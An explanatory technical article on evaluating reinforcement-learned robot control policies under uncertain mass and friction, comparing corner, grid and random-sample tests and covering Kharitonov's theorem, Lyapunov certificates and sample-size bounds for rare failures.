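# Testing learned control policies at extreme physical parameters and at random samples

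## Physical parameters, scores and the choice of test conditions

A control policy is a rule that turns a machine's sensor readings into commands for its motors, usually many times a second. In a learned policy, the rule is most often a neural network, and reinforcement learning sets its weights. The policy acts, a reward function scores every step (for example, with credit for moving forward and a deduction for wasted effort), and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total score. Engineers use such policies to make legged robots walk, to fly drones and to damp vibrations in car drivetrains.

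Engineers train most control policies in simulation, on a model whose masses and friction never quite match those of the real machine. So before relying on a policy, they want to know how it performs when those values change. They pick some values, run the policy at each, and combine the results into a score. The same policy can score well or badly depending on how they pick the values and combine the results.

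### Training in a simulator

Early in training, a policy acts more or less at random, which can damage an expensive robot. According to *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026), training on hardware is rarely practical because exploratory actions can drive the machine into unsafe states and collecting enough data is expensive. Simulation is also fast. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes modern simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors. According to *Physical AI* (2026), policies for legged robots now routinely move from simulation to the real machine without retraining. Manipulation is harder, and engineers typically add some real data.

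The physical parameters of a simulated robot are numbers that a short script can change. MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in this research, stores a body's mass as a single number in the model file. Friction at a contact takes three numbers, for sliding, twisting and rolling, and MuJoCo's *XML Reference* lists their defaults as 1, 0.005 and 0.0001. The example code in *Domain randomization*, a documentation page for the simulator Genesis World, loads eight copies of a four-legged robot at once. It then multiplies the friction of every link by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, and its mass by a random factor between 0.75 and 1.25.

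Finding the right values for physical parameters is hard because some properties are difficult to measure precisely and some change over time. Aljalbout and colleagues note that a policy trained with the wrong values may overshoot or undershoot on the real machine.

### The return at one setting, and the box of settings

Write θ for the list of physical parameters, for example θ = (friction, mass). An episode is one run of the policy from start to finish, and its return is the total reward along the way, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expected return at θ is

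J(θ) = E[ Σ γ^t · r_t ], summed over the steps t = 0, 1, …, T of an episode,

where r_t is the reward at step t and the simulator runs with its parameters at θ. J also depends on the policy, but during a test the policy no longer changes, so θ is the only thing left to vary.

The expectation is there because two episodes at the same θ can differ: the robot may start in a slightly different pose, or noise may enter its sensors. In practice testers estimate J(θ) by averaging. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method...*, ran 30 episodes at each setting they tested. (Notation varies: they write ω for the physical parameters, and Yonezawa and colleagues write ξ. Where a paper measures an error instead of a return, low is good and the worst case is the highest value.)

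Nobody knows the exact θ of the real machine, but an engineer can often give a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. The parameter box is the set of all combinations within those limits. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a suite of robustness benchmarks built on MuJoCo, includes the Walker, a flat, two-legged figure with seven body parts and six motorized hinges that has to walk forward. In the two-parameter version, ground friction ranges from 0.1 to 4.0 and torso mass from 0.1 to 5.0 kg. The nominal values, which are the simulator's defaults, are 0.7 for friction and 3.53 kg for mass.

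This box is a rectangle when plotted with friction on the horizontal axis and mass on the vertical axis. The nominal robot is well off-center, about 15% of the way up the friction range and 70% of the way up the mass range.

### Three scores

Average performance is the expected value of J(θ) when θ follows a probability distribution ρ over the box. Testers have to choose ρ, and without better information they usually choose the uniform distribution, which weights all parts of the box equally but probably does not match the floors a robot will actually walk on.

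Worst-case performance is the minimum of J(θ) over the box. Its definition uses the box's limits but no distribution over θ, so it depends heavily on those limits. Widening the box can lower the worst case but never raise it.

The tail average is the mean of J(θ) over the worst fraction α of conditions, known in the technical literature as conditional value at risk, or CVaR. If q is the value that J(θ) falls below with probability α, the tail average is E[ J(θ) | J(θ) ≤ q ]. At α = 1 it equals average performance, and as α shrinks toward zero it approaches the worst case. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it equivalently as the expected return after an adversary has reweighted the probabilities within a fixed budget. At α = 0.1, the adversary can make any outcome up to ten times as likely. The tail average is therefore a sensible score for someone who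 has a rough idea of ρ but could be wrong about it by some factor.

A policy's score over the hardest conditions depends on how large a share of conditions is included. In *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026) varied the engine strength of a simulated lunar lander. Policies trained in the ordinary way, for average performance, scored 243.0 over the harder half of conditions and 185.5 over the hardest tenth. They label the second figure CVaR with subscript 0.9, but other papers write 0.1 for the same tenth, so readers cannot tell the size of the tail from the subscript alone.

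A tail can also consist of episodes instead of conditions. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), the score is the mean cost of the ten highest-cost episodes out of 100, and those episodes may differ from the rest only by chance. Suppose a robot falls in one in twenty episodes on every surface and at every weight. Its tail over episodes is bad, but J(θ) is the same under every condition, so its tail over conditions equals its average.

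### Corners, grid and random sample

A corner is a point of the box at which every parameter is at its lower or upper limit. Walker's box has four:

- friction 0.1, mass 0.1: a very light torso on slick ground
- friction 0.1, mass 5.0: a heavy torso on slick ground
- friction 4.0, mass 0.1: a very light torso on ground with extreme grip
- friction 4.0, mass 5.0: a heavy torso on ground with extreme grip

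A corner set tests these points and nothing else. The nominal robot is not among them.

A dense grid fills in the rest of the range by combining ten evenly spaced friction values (0.1, 0.53, 0.97 and so on up to 4.0) with ten evenly spaced masses (0.1, 0.64, 1.19 and so on up to 5.0), for 100 conditions in total. Four are corners, 32 lie along the edges, and 64 lie inside. Only the first two friction values are below the nominal 0.7, so 80 of the 100 conditions have higher friction than the default. Someone concerned mainly with slippery floors might prefer a different spacing.

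Random sampling, or Monte Carlo testing, draws the conditions from a distribution over the box. One hundred uniform draws spread unevenly. If you divide the rectangle into 100 equal cells, on average about 37 stay empty while others hold two or three draws. Almost no draw lands exactly on a corner, and on average only one of the 100 lands near one, meaning within 5% of a limit in both parameters. More than a third of samples of this size have no draw near a corner. But the sample covers 100 different values of friction and 100 of mass, where the grid has ten of each.

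A space of d parameters has 2^d corners, and a grid with m values per parameter has m^d conditions. The tester chooses the size of a random sample. Yonezawa and colleagues varied eight quantities (six physical parameters and two target levels for the controller), which gives 256 corners. A grid with ten values for each quantity would have 100 million conditions.

### Which conditions, and how to combine them

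Choosing the test conditions and combining the results into a score are separate decisions. Any set of conditions can be used with any score, so one can take the worst case over random samples or the average over a corner set.

| Test set | Mean of the results | Minimum of the results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | Estimate of average performance under the sampling distribution | Worst condition that happened to be in the sample |
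| Dense grid | Average with equal weight on every grid point | Worst grid point |
| Corner set | Average over extreme combinations only | Worst corner |

Yonezawa and colleagues tested their drivetrain controller on 100 random systems and on all 256 corners, and summarized both tests by the mean and standard deviation of the tracking error. Their corner test therefore describes typical behavior at the extremes, and the mean could hide a disastrous result at a single corner. Suppose a Walker policy has returns of 900, 2,600, 4,100 and 4,400 at its four corners. The mean is 3,000 and the minimum is 900. Neither measures average performance over the whole box, because both use only the corners.

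Apart from noise in the estimates, the lowest score on any finite test set can't be below the true worst-case score. It may well be higher, because the worst condition may lie between the tested points or, for a corner set, inside the box.

Even when the test conditions are fixed, the way their scores are combined can reverse a ranking. In one task, Tanabe and colleagues tested policies for a four-legged robot with two uncertain masses on a 10 by 10 grid, and scored them by both mean and minimum return. Policies trained for average return had a mean of 6,320 and a minimum of 1,640. Policies trained with the researchers' own method, M2TD3, which aims to improve the worst case, had a mean of 5,440 and a minimum of 4,130. Choosing by the mean would therefore favor the policies trained for average return, although their minimum is 2,490 lower.

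### What a constant θ leaves out

All of these definitions hold θ constant within an episode. Tanabe and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and give two situations where it is reasonable. A single controller may have to work on many manufactured robot arms that differ slightly from one another, or an arm may age too slowly to change noticeably within an episode. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, call this the static model. They contrast it with a dynamic model, in which the physics may change at every time step, and argue that the static model is usually the appropriate one in practice.

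Many conditions fall outside it, though. A walking robot may cross from carpet to wet tile halfway through a run. Battery voltage drops under load, which reduces the available motor torque. Aljalbout and colleagues list this among the effects that simulators rarely model.

The dynamic model allows θ to stay constant, so the dynamic worst case is at least as bad as the static one. If the real parameters shift mid-run, a constant-θ test can overstate robustness. In theory, the two worst cases are equal for policies that act on the current state alone, provided the uncertainty is "rectangular", meaning roughly that the worst-case physics can be chosen independently for every state and action. A box of physical parameters doesn't meet this condition, because a torso, for example, has the same mass whatever the robot is doing. Zouitine and colleagues write in the RRLS paper that most real-life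 situations don't meet it either.

Assuming too much change can also lower scores. Tanabe and colleagues attribute one rival training method's poor scores to its assumption that the worst parameters can switch at every step, which made its policies too cautious.

### Domain randomization: training for the average

Domain randomization is the common way to prepare a policy for uncertain physics. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a new θ from a distribution over the box and keeps it until the episode ends. Training is otherwise unchanged. Genesis World instead recommends drawing the masses and friction once per training run, so that each parallel copy keeps its own values throughout. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a box with ground friction from 0.05 to 1.5 and an added base mass from −1 to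 5 kg, which allows for the weight of navigation equipment.

This training maximizes the expected value of J(θ) over the distribution, which is the average performance defined above. That average can rise even when performance in the worst condition falls. With 100 equally likely conditions, a gain of 11 points of return in each of 99 outweighs a loss of 1,000 in the last. In a pole-balancing task from Tanabe and colleagues, with pole masses from 1 to 31, policies trained with domain randomization averaged 932 over ten test masses but only 318 at the worst one. They did well over most of the range and poorly with light poles.

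Wider training ranges don't necessarily help. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that training across very different dynamics can make a policy conservative even on the nominal robot, and that implausible combinations of parameters can teach it the wrong behavior. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a two-legged robot trained over a very wide range learned to walk on its knees. This kept its center of mass low and made it stable across the training range, but the task was to walk upright.

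## When the worst case lies at a corner, and when it does not

A corner set gives the true worst-case score only if the lowest expected return in the box lies at one of its corners. A short proof guarantees this for some systems, but for others it is false, and a controller can pass at every corner and still fail over most of the box.

### No dips along any single parameter

Hold every parameter but one constant, and plot the expected return J as the remaining one moves from its lower to its upper limit. The curve may rise, fall, stay level, or climb to a peak and come down again. What matters is that it has no interior dip. In symbols, for any three values a < t < b of that parameter,

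J(t) ≥ min( J(a), J(b) ).

Mathematicians call such a curve quasi-concave. If J is quasi-concave in each parameter, whatever the values of the others, then no point in the box is worse than the worst corner.

To prove this, we can start at any point in the box and move to a corner one parameter at a time. For example, the Walker might start with friction 1.5 and a torso mass of 2 kg. We first keep the mass at 2 kg and change the friction to 0.1 or 4.0, whichever gives the lower return. Because the curve has no dip, that return is no higher than the one at 1.5. We then keep the new friction and change the mass to 0.1 or 5.0 kg by the same rule. The return again falls or stays the same, and the Walker is now at a corner. With d parameters, this takes d moves. Since the starting point could be the worst point in the box, the worst corner must be just as bad.

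The condition applies only to lines parallel to the axes. For example, let J = θ₁·θ₂, with both parameters running from −1 to 1. Along the diagonal from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), J dips from 1 to 0 and rises back to 1. But J is linear in each parameter separately, so the proof still applies, and the minimum of −1 is at the other two corners. A tester who tried only the corners where both parameters are low or both are high would see a score of 1 each time and miss the minimum.

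If extra mass and lower friction each make performance worse, whatever the value of the other, the worst case must be the corner with the heaviest torso and lowest friction, so testing that corner is enough. When J = θ₁·θ₂, however, the worse end of one parameter's range depends on the sign of the other parameter.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A shallow dip does no harm if its bottom stays above the worst corner.

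### Kharitonov's theorem

Control theorists have studied the same question for linear systems since the late 1970s, usually asking about stability instead of return. Consider the system ẋ = Ax, where x lists positions and velocities measured from a rest point, and the matrix A describes the machine together with its controller. The system is stable if x returns to zero from every start. This depends on the characteristic polynomial

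p(s) = det(sI − A) = a₀ + a₁s + a₂s² + … + aₙsⁿ.

The roots of the characteristic polynomial are the eigenvalues of A, and the system is stable exactly when all of them have negative real parts. The largest real part, with its sign reversed, is the rate at which the slowest disturbance dies out. This decay rate can serve as J, since the system is stable when it is positive, and the worst case is its lowest value.

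Now suppose that each coefficient can take any value in its own interval, independently of the rest. A polynomial of degree 9 has ten coefficients, so this box has 1,024 corners. Kharitonov proved in 1978 that four of them settle the matter. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kharitonov polynomial theory* lists the four. With L for a coefficient's lower limit and U for its upper limit, starting from a₀, they are:

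- L L U U L L U U …
- U U L L U U L L …
- U L L U U L L U …
- L U U L L U U L …

If these four polynomials are stable, so is every polynomial in the box.

The cubic case is easy to check by hand. A cubic with positive coefficients is stable exactly when a₁a₂ > a₀a₃. This inequality is hardest to satisfy when a₁ and a₂ are at their lower limits and a₀ and a₃ are at their upper limits, which is the pattern U L L U.

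For higher degrees the argument is geometric. When s = jω, where j is the imaginary unit and ω is a frequency, even powers of s are real and odd powers are imaginary. The real part of p(jω) is therefore a₀ − a₂ω² + a₄ω⁴ − …, and the imaginary part contains only the odd-numbered coefficients. Because the two parts share no coefficients, they vary independently, and at each frequency the possible values of p(jω) fill an upright rectangle in the complex plane. Its corners are the values of the four polynomials above at that frequency.

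If the box held both stable and unstable polynomials, then on the way from one to the other some root would have to cross the imaginary axis, and the rectangle at the frequency where it crossed would contain zero. At ω = 0 the rectangle is the interval for a₀, which is positive, so zero would have to enter through an edge as ω increases. Suppose that edge is horizontal, with one end to the left of zero and one to the right. For a stable polynomial, p(jω) turns counterclockwise around zero as ω grows, so the right end would be moving up and the left end down. But the edge has to stay horizontal, so the box cannot contain an unstable polynomial.

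The root-crossing step assumes that the leading coefficient never reaches zero, though it might if a mass range included zero. *Kharitonov's Theorem with Degree Drop* (2025) gives an elementary proof that also covers this case.

### Why mass and friction usually break the assumption

Kharitonov's theorem needs coefficients that vary independently, and physical parameters rarely allow it. Take an upright pendulum with mass m, length ℓ and joint friction μ, and a motor that applies the torque −k₁·(angle) − k₂·(angular velocity). Near the upright position its characteristic polynomial, multiplied through by mℓ², is

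mℓ²·s² + (μ + k₂)·s + (k₁ − mgℓ).

A heavier pendulum raises the first coefficient and lowers the last. Friction appears only once, but mass and length each appear twice.

An engineer can still give each coefficient an interval wide enough to cover all its possible values and then check the four polynomials. Passing this check proves stability, but failing it is inconclusive. For example, the family s³ + q·s² + 2s + q, with q between 1 and 3, is stable for every q because 2q > q. But letting the two coefficients that contain q vary independently adds polynomials that no value of q produces, including s³ + s² + 2s + 3, which is unstable because 2·1 < 3.

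The edge theorem (Bartlett, Hollot and Huang, 1988) allows coefficients to share parameters, as long as each coefficient is affine in them, meaning it is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each parameter. The family is then stable if and only if every edge of the parameter box is stable. On an edge, one parameter runs through its whole range while the others stay at their limits. A box with two parameters has four edges, and a box with eight has 1,024 edges and 256 corners.

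Checking only the ends of the edges isn't enough. Consider

(9 − 8q)·s³ + 4s² + 4s + (1 + 8q), with q from 0 to 1.

The stability condition is 16 > 9 at both q = 0 and q = 1, so the system is stable at both ends of the range. At q = 0.5 the condition becomes 16 > 25, which is false. The system is unstable for all q between 1/8 and 7/8, three quarters of the range, because q moves two coefficients in opposite directions and their product is largest in the middle.

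Whether corners suffice can also depend on the controller. In *Parametric Robust Control and System Identification*, a report for NASA, Keel (1996) considered a fixed linear controller connected to a machine whose response to commands is a ratio of two polynomials with independent coefficients. In general, an engineer has to check up to 32 line segments, but the 16 corner combinations are enough if the controller's polynomials have a special form. Replacing the controller can therefore invalidate a corner test even if the machine and the box stay the same.

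The edge theorem doesn't cover products such as mℓ², or boxes in which the entries of A vary instead of the coefficients of p. For n by n matrices with n at least 3, a guarantee in general requires checking all faces of dimension 2n − 4, which is four for a system with four state variables.

*A new vertex result for robustness problems with interval matrix uncertainty* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2007) states that corner results for the stability of interval matrices hold only for very special classes, including symmetric matrices. The proof at the start of this section applies to the symmetric case because the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix A is the maximum of xᵀAx over all vectors x of length 1. For each x, xᵀAx is linear in A, and a maximum of linear functions has no interior peak. The decay rate is the negative of the largest eigenvalue, so it has no interior dip.

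### Stable at both ends, unstable in between

Two state variables and one parameter are enough for the corner test to fail badly. Let

A(λ) = [[−1, 4λ], [4(1−λ), −1]], with λ from 0 to 1.

Without coupling, each of the two variables decays at rate 1. The second variable feeds into the first with strength 4λ, and the first feeds into the second with strength 4(1−λ). The eigenvalues are −1 ± 4√(λ(1−λ)).

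| λ | Larger eigenvalue | Behavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | stable |
| 0.05 | −0.13 | stable |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | unstable |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | unstable |
| 0.5 | 1 | unstable |
| 1 | −1 | stable |

The values are symmetric about λ = 0.5. At λ = 0 and λ = 1, one of the two links has strength zero, so a disturbance can pass from one variable to the other but not back. At λ = 0.5, both links have strength 2, and each variable amplifies the other. The system is unstable when λ(1−λ) > 1/16, which holds for λ between about 0.067 and 0.933, or 87% of the range.

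A corner test covers only λ = 0 and λ = 1, and both pass comfortably with a decay rate of 1. But eight of ten evenly spaced values would fail, and a single uniform random draw would find a failure with a probability of 87%.

Whether the worst case lies at a corner depends on how the parameters are chosen. Suppose the two link strengths, a and b, vary independently from 0 to 4. The larger eigenvalue is then −1 + √(ab), which rises with both a and b, so the worst case is the corner a = b = 4. The eigenvalue there is 3, so a corner test would correctly show that the box contains unstable systems. But it would exaggerate the danger for the original system, where a + b = 4 and the eigenvalue never exceeds 1.

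### One Lyapunov function for all corners

Corners can still certify a whole box of linear systems, provided they pass a stricter test together. A Lyapunov function V(x) is an energy-like quantity that is zero at the rest point, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. If one exists, the system must settle. For linear systems it is enough to look for V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive. Along a trajectory of ẋ = Ax,

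dV/dt = xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x,

so V decreases if the matrix AᵀP + PA is negative definite, meaning that this expression is negative for every nonzero x.

With P held constant, AᵀP + PA is linear in A. Suppose the same P works for all the corner matrices A₁, …, A_N. Any other matrix in the box is a weighted average A = Σ αᵢAᵢ, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and

AᵀP + PA = Σ αᵢ(AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ).

The right side is an average of negative definite matrices, so it is negative definite too. V therefore decreases for every system in the box.

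Separate stability at each corner is a weaker condition, because each corner may need a different P, and then the sum above no longer works. In the A(λ) example, each end has its own Lyapunov function, but no single function works for both, because the midpoint is unstable.

Weaker links change this. Replace the 4 in A(λ) with a number k. The larger eigenvalue is highest at the midpoint, where it equals k/2 − 1, so the system is stable for all λ exactly when k < 2. Now try V = x₁² + x₂², for which P is the identity matrix. For every λ,

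A + Aᵀ = [[−2, k], [k, −2]],

which has the eigenvalues −2 ± k and is negative definite exactly when k < 2. With k = 1.5, checking this one function at the two ends certifies the entire range. With k = 4 it fails at both ends, although both are stable.

The test is exact in this example but often too strict. A common P makes V decrease at every moment, whichever matrix in the box applies, so it also proves stability when parameters change during a run. Vlassis and Jungers (2013), in *Polytopic uncertainty for linear systems*, call constant parameters "fixed uncertainty" and changing ones "switching uncertainty". Some systems are stable for every constant value but not under switching, and these have no common P. Failing to find one therefore doesn't prove that a machine with constant mass and friction is unstable.

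The averaging step also requires every matrix in the box to be a weighted average of the corner matrices. This holds when the entries of A are affine in the parameters or also contain products of different parameters, but quotients such as 1/(mℓ²) don't qualify. An engineer can instead give each matrix entry its own interval, but this includes combinations of entries that no real machine has.

### Extending the certificate to neural networks

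With a neural network as the controller, the loop is no longer linear. Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, handle this by bounding each neuron's activation function. Near the rest point, its graph lies between two straight lines, which a quadratic inequality can express. They add these inequalities, with adjustable weights, to the Lyapunov condition. If the combined condition holds, V decreases for all activation functions between the lines, including the network's own.

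The paper then rewrites the condition so that it depends only linearly on the matrices A, which describes the machine's own motion, and B, which describes the effect of the commands. The averaging argument then works as before. If the same P and the same set of weights satisfy the condition at every corner, the network stabilizes every linear system in the box from any starting state inside the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1.

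One example in the paper is a pendulum whose length lies between 0.49 and 0.51 m. Its controller is a network with two layers of 32 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning, and its torque limit is 0.7 N·m. The corner condition certified a region of starting states with an area of 1.561. A condition that doesn't enumerate the corners certified an area of 1.560 and took 0.5 seconds instead of 3.0. The certified region shrank as the range of lengths widened.

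The corner condition scales badly. With n state variables and m motor commands, the matrices have n(n+m) entries, so there can be up to 2^(n(n+m)) corners. Zhang and Xu also tested a system of carts connected by springs and dampers, whose constants were uncertain by 5% in either direction:

| Number of carts | Corner condition | Fastest condition without corners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 s | 0.10 s |
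| 2 | 2.2 s | 0.14 s |
| 3 | 673 s | 0.17 s |
| 4 | unfinished after 3 hours | 0.32 s |

Giving up the corners reduced the certified volume very little in these examples. With three carts, the faster method certified a volume less than 1% smaller.

*Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability* (Talukder and Kumar, 2021) allows the machine to be nonlinear and its parameters to change over time within known bounds. It treats the nonlinearity and the parameter changes together as a bounded disturbance to a linear system. The controller is a linear rule plus a neural network, and the stability certificate covers every network whose output changes no faster than a computed limit, so the network can be trained for high reward within that limit without losing stability. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close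 Approach* (Zenati, Aouf and colleagues, 2023) also avoids corners, by bounding how far a network-controlled system can stray from a trusted reference.

These methods are hard to apply to a system like the Walker. Talukder and Kumar assume smooth dynamics and a rest point that does not move when the parameters change, but a walking robot's feet strike the ground and it has no rest point to return to. All three certificates concern stability or deviation from a target, and a robot can be stable and still earn a poor return because it hardly moves.

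### Where interior dips could come from

Even a stable linear machine can perform worst in the middle of a parameter's range. Suppose a motor shakes a mass on a spring at 10 radians per second, with a stiffness of 100 N/m, a damping constant of 1 N·s/m, and a mass anywhere from 0.5 to 2 kg. For each newton of shaking force, the mass swings about 2 cm either way at 0.5 kg and 1 cm at 2 kg. At 1 kg, the natural frequency matches the frequency of the shaking, and the mass swings 10 cm. Testing only the two extreme masses would underestimate the worst vibration by a factor of five.

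Walking adds contact between the feet and the ground. On very slick ground every foot slides, but a robot may still shuffle along slowly without falling. On ground with extreme grip, no foot slides. At intermediate friction, a foot may hold at the start of a step and then slip when the push is hardest. A fall usually ends the episode, so a small change in friction can cause a large drop in return.

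Some feedback loops are stable at low gain (the strength of the response to an error) and at high gain, but unstable in between. A heavier machine has a lower gain because the same torque moves it less, so the loop could be unstable at a medium mass but stable at both extremes. Motor limits also affect the gain. A saturated motor, one already at its limit, doesn't respond to a larger command, so during large motions the loop behaves as if the gain were lower. Which masses make the loop unstable therefore depends on how hard the robot has been pushed.

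The policy itself may help make intermediate friction worse than either extreme. A network can learn to take short steps when the feet slide and long steps when they grip. At intermediate friction, the sensor readings may resemble first one case and then the other, and the robot could stumble as the policy switches between the two gaits.

Other considerations suggest that the worst case lies at a corner. When a light robot overshoots and a heavy one lacks the torque to lift itself, the return peaks in between and the worst case is at one of the ends. The pole-balancing policies of Tanabe and colleagues, which did poorly with light poles, fit this pattern. Domain randomization makes it more likely, because it trains the policy on almost no samples near the corners. With eight parameters, only one uniform draw in 100 million comes within 5% of a limit in all of them. The corners are therefore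 a sensible place to look first when testing a learned policy, but the theorems that would make testing them sufficient don't apply.

### The cost of an exact answer

Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for every problem in a class called NP, which includes many scheduling and routing problems. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows like a power of the problem's size, not exponentially. Most experts believe that no efficient algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem.

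Finding the worst case can be NP-hard even when it is sure to lie at a corner. Suppose each parameter ranges from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The expression θ₁ + θ₂ − θ₁θ₂ equals 1 if at least one of the two is true and 0 if both are false, so it encodes the requirement "θ₁ or θ₂". Let J be minus the sum of many such expressions, some with 1 − θ in place of θ. J is linear in each parameter, so its minimum is at a corner that satisfies the most requirements. Finding that corner is the maximum 2-satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. Trying all corners is feasible for eight parameters, but thirty parameters have more than a billion corners.

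When the worst case may lie in the interior, testing stability can be hard even with a complete list of the corners. Vlassis and Jungers start from such a list and ask whether every weighted average of the listed matrices is stable. Deciding this is NP-hard in both continuous and discrete time, whether the uncertainty is fixed or switching.

For discrete steps with fixed uncertainty, their proof turns any network of points and links into a set of matrices, one for each point. Some average of the matrices is unstable exactly when the network contains a large enough clique, a group of points that are all linked to one another. Every corner matrix is stable by the same margin, so testing the corners doesn't show whether an unstable average exists or where it is. Finding one amounts to finding a large clique, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

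*Checking robust nonsingularity is NP-hard* shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether A₀ + r₁A₁ + … + r_kA_k stays nonsingular (has no zero eigenvalue) throughout the parameter box where r₁, …, r_k each lie between 0 and 1. An eigenvalue of zero puts a continuous-time linear system at the border of stability, so this problem is closely related to robust stability.

NP-hardness concerns how effort grows on the hardest cases. It doesn't rule out analyzing a system with two uncertain masses, and Vlassis and Jungers point to practical methods that often give satisfactory answers. Testers of a learned policy face a further difficulty, even with a single parameter, because a simulator estimates J only at the values they try. Unless they can bound how quickly J changes between those values, no finite number of runs can rule out a narrow dip, and they can only sample the interior or search it with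 an optimizer.

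## What random samples can show about rare failures

A tester who can't find the worst condition in the box can still use independent random draws and a short calculation to put an upper bound on how common bad conditions are. This works for a return J of any shape. But the bound applies to the share of the sampling distribution that is bad, and a failure at one corner of the box may occupy a tiny share.

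### The sample-size rule

Suppose a tester draws N conditions independently from a distribution ρ over the box and notes the lowest return among them. To see how much of the distribution could still be worse, rank all conditions from worst to best and mark off the worst ones until they hold a share ε of the probability. One draw misses this marked group with probability 1 − ε, and N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^N. If at least one draw lands in the group, at most a share ε of the distribution is worse than the worst draw. For this to hold with confidence 1 − δ, the tester needs (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ, which gives

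N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.01, the rule gives 299 draws at 95% confidence and 459 at 99%. When ε is small, 95% confidence takes about 3/ε draws. By the same rule, after 100 draws a tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 3% of the distribution is worse than the worst draw. Yonezawa and colleagues tested their drivetrain controller on 100 random systems, so the rule supports no stronger claim about that test at that confidence.

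Tempo, Bai and Dabbene published bounds of this kind for control systems in *Probabilistic robustness analysis* (1997). Bai, Tempo and Fu state the rule in the form above in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, and note that Khargonekar and Tikku derived it independently. They compare it with the older Chernoff bound, which applies when the tester wants to estimate the failing share itself to within ε. This estimate takes ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) draws, or 18,445 for one percentage point at 95% confidence.

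The rule is exact when no two conditions tie. Ties are common, for instance when a robot falls at its first step throughout a region of conditions and so scores zero. Chen and Zhou (2008), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, proved that the rule still holds with ties, which can only raise the true confidence. Suppose the robot scores zero in 5% of conditions and never scores lower. The statement about the worst 1% is then wrong only if none of the 299 draws comes from that 5%, which has a probability below one in four million.

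The theorem also covers the second-worst draw, the third-worst and so on. A tester who wants to discard the lowest result, perhaps because the simulator glitched, can make the same 1% statement about the second-lowest. At 95% confidence, this requires 473 draws instead of 299.

If each draw is one episode at a random condition, ε is a share of episodes, and poor results caused by chance within an episode count along with those caused by difficult physical parameters. If each draw is an average over several episodes, the remaining noise tends to push the lowest average below the true value.

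### Why the number of parameters drops out

The derivation does not depend on the number of parameters, d, because each draw has a 0.01 probability of landing in the worst 1% whether the box has two parameters or two hundred. Bai and colleagues explain that the rule limits the bad region's share of the box's volume, so a larger box permits a larger bad region.

However, the worst draw may be far from the worst condition. The part of the box within 5% of the worst point in every parameter holds at most 0.1^d of the volume, so each extra parameter multiplies the number of draws needed to reach it by at least ten. The number of draws needed to get within a fixed distance of the true minimum of the return J also generally grows exponentially with d, even if the tester knows how fast J can change from one point to the next.

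The rule also does not bound how severe the remaining failures can be. If the lowest of 299 returns is 900, the lowest return in the untested 1% could be 890 or −10,000, and the calculation would be the same.

An example from the same paper shows that a small percentage of the parameter space can still leave a large region where failures are possible. The example has a fourth-degree characteristic polynomial with four parameters, each between −0.5 and 0.5. A box certified by Kharitonov's theorem could extend at most 0.01 from the center in each direction. Bai and colleagues drew 4,603 points uniformly from the full box and found a stable system every time, so with 99% confidence at most 0.1% of the box is worse than the worst draw. They say this makes the volume at least 6,250,000 times larger than that of the certified box, in return for a small risk.

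But when the first parameter equals 0.01, the constant coefficient is zero and the polynomial has a root at zero, so a disturbance need not die out. This happens on a slice through the box, close to its center. The slice has no volume, so uniform draws will essentially never hit it, however many there are. The systems near it are barely stable. The worst one drawn had a decay rate of 0.0000042, so if time is in seconds, a disturbance would take almost two days to halve. The 0.1% bound is correct, but few engineers would accept a machine that recovers this slowly.

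### A failure at one corner

Suppose a policy scores 0 when each of d parameters is in the outer tenth of its range, at one particular end, and 1,000 otherwise. For example, it might fail only with a very heavy torso on very slick ground. Under uniform sampling, each sample has a 0.1^d probability of landing in the failure region.

| Parameters | Failing share | Average return | Chance that 100 draws all miss | Draws for a 95% chance of a hit | Corners |
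| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1% | 990 | 37% | 299 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 999 | 90% | 2,995 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 999.9 | 99% | 29,956 | 16 |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 999.99999 | 99.9999% | about 300 million | 256 |

A rare failure is hard to detect from the average return. With two parameters, the average falls by 10 points. If returns elsewhere have a standard deviation of 100, an average over 100 draws has a standard error of 10, so the drop is hard to distinguish from sampling noise. The sample minimum is more useful, but only if a draw lands in the failure region.

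Apart from noise, a corner set is certain to find this failure, and it needs only 2^d conditions for d parameters. A grid with ten values per parameter also finds it if those values include the limits. With two parameters, exactly one of the grid's 100 points, the corner, lies in the failing region, so the grid's mean score is 990 and its minimum is 0.

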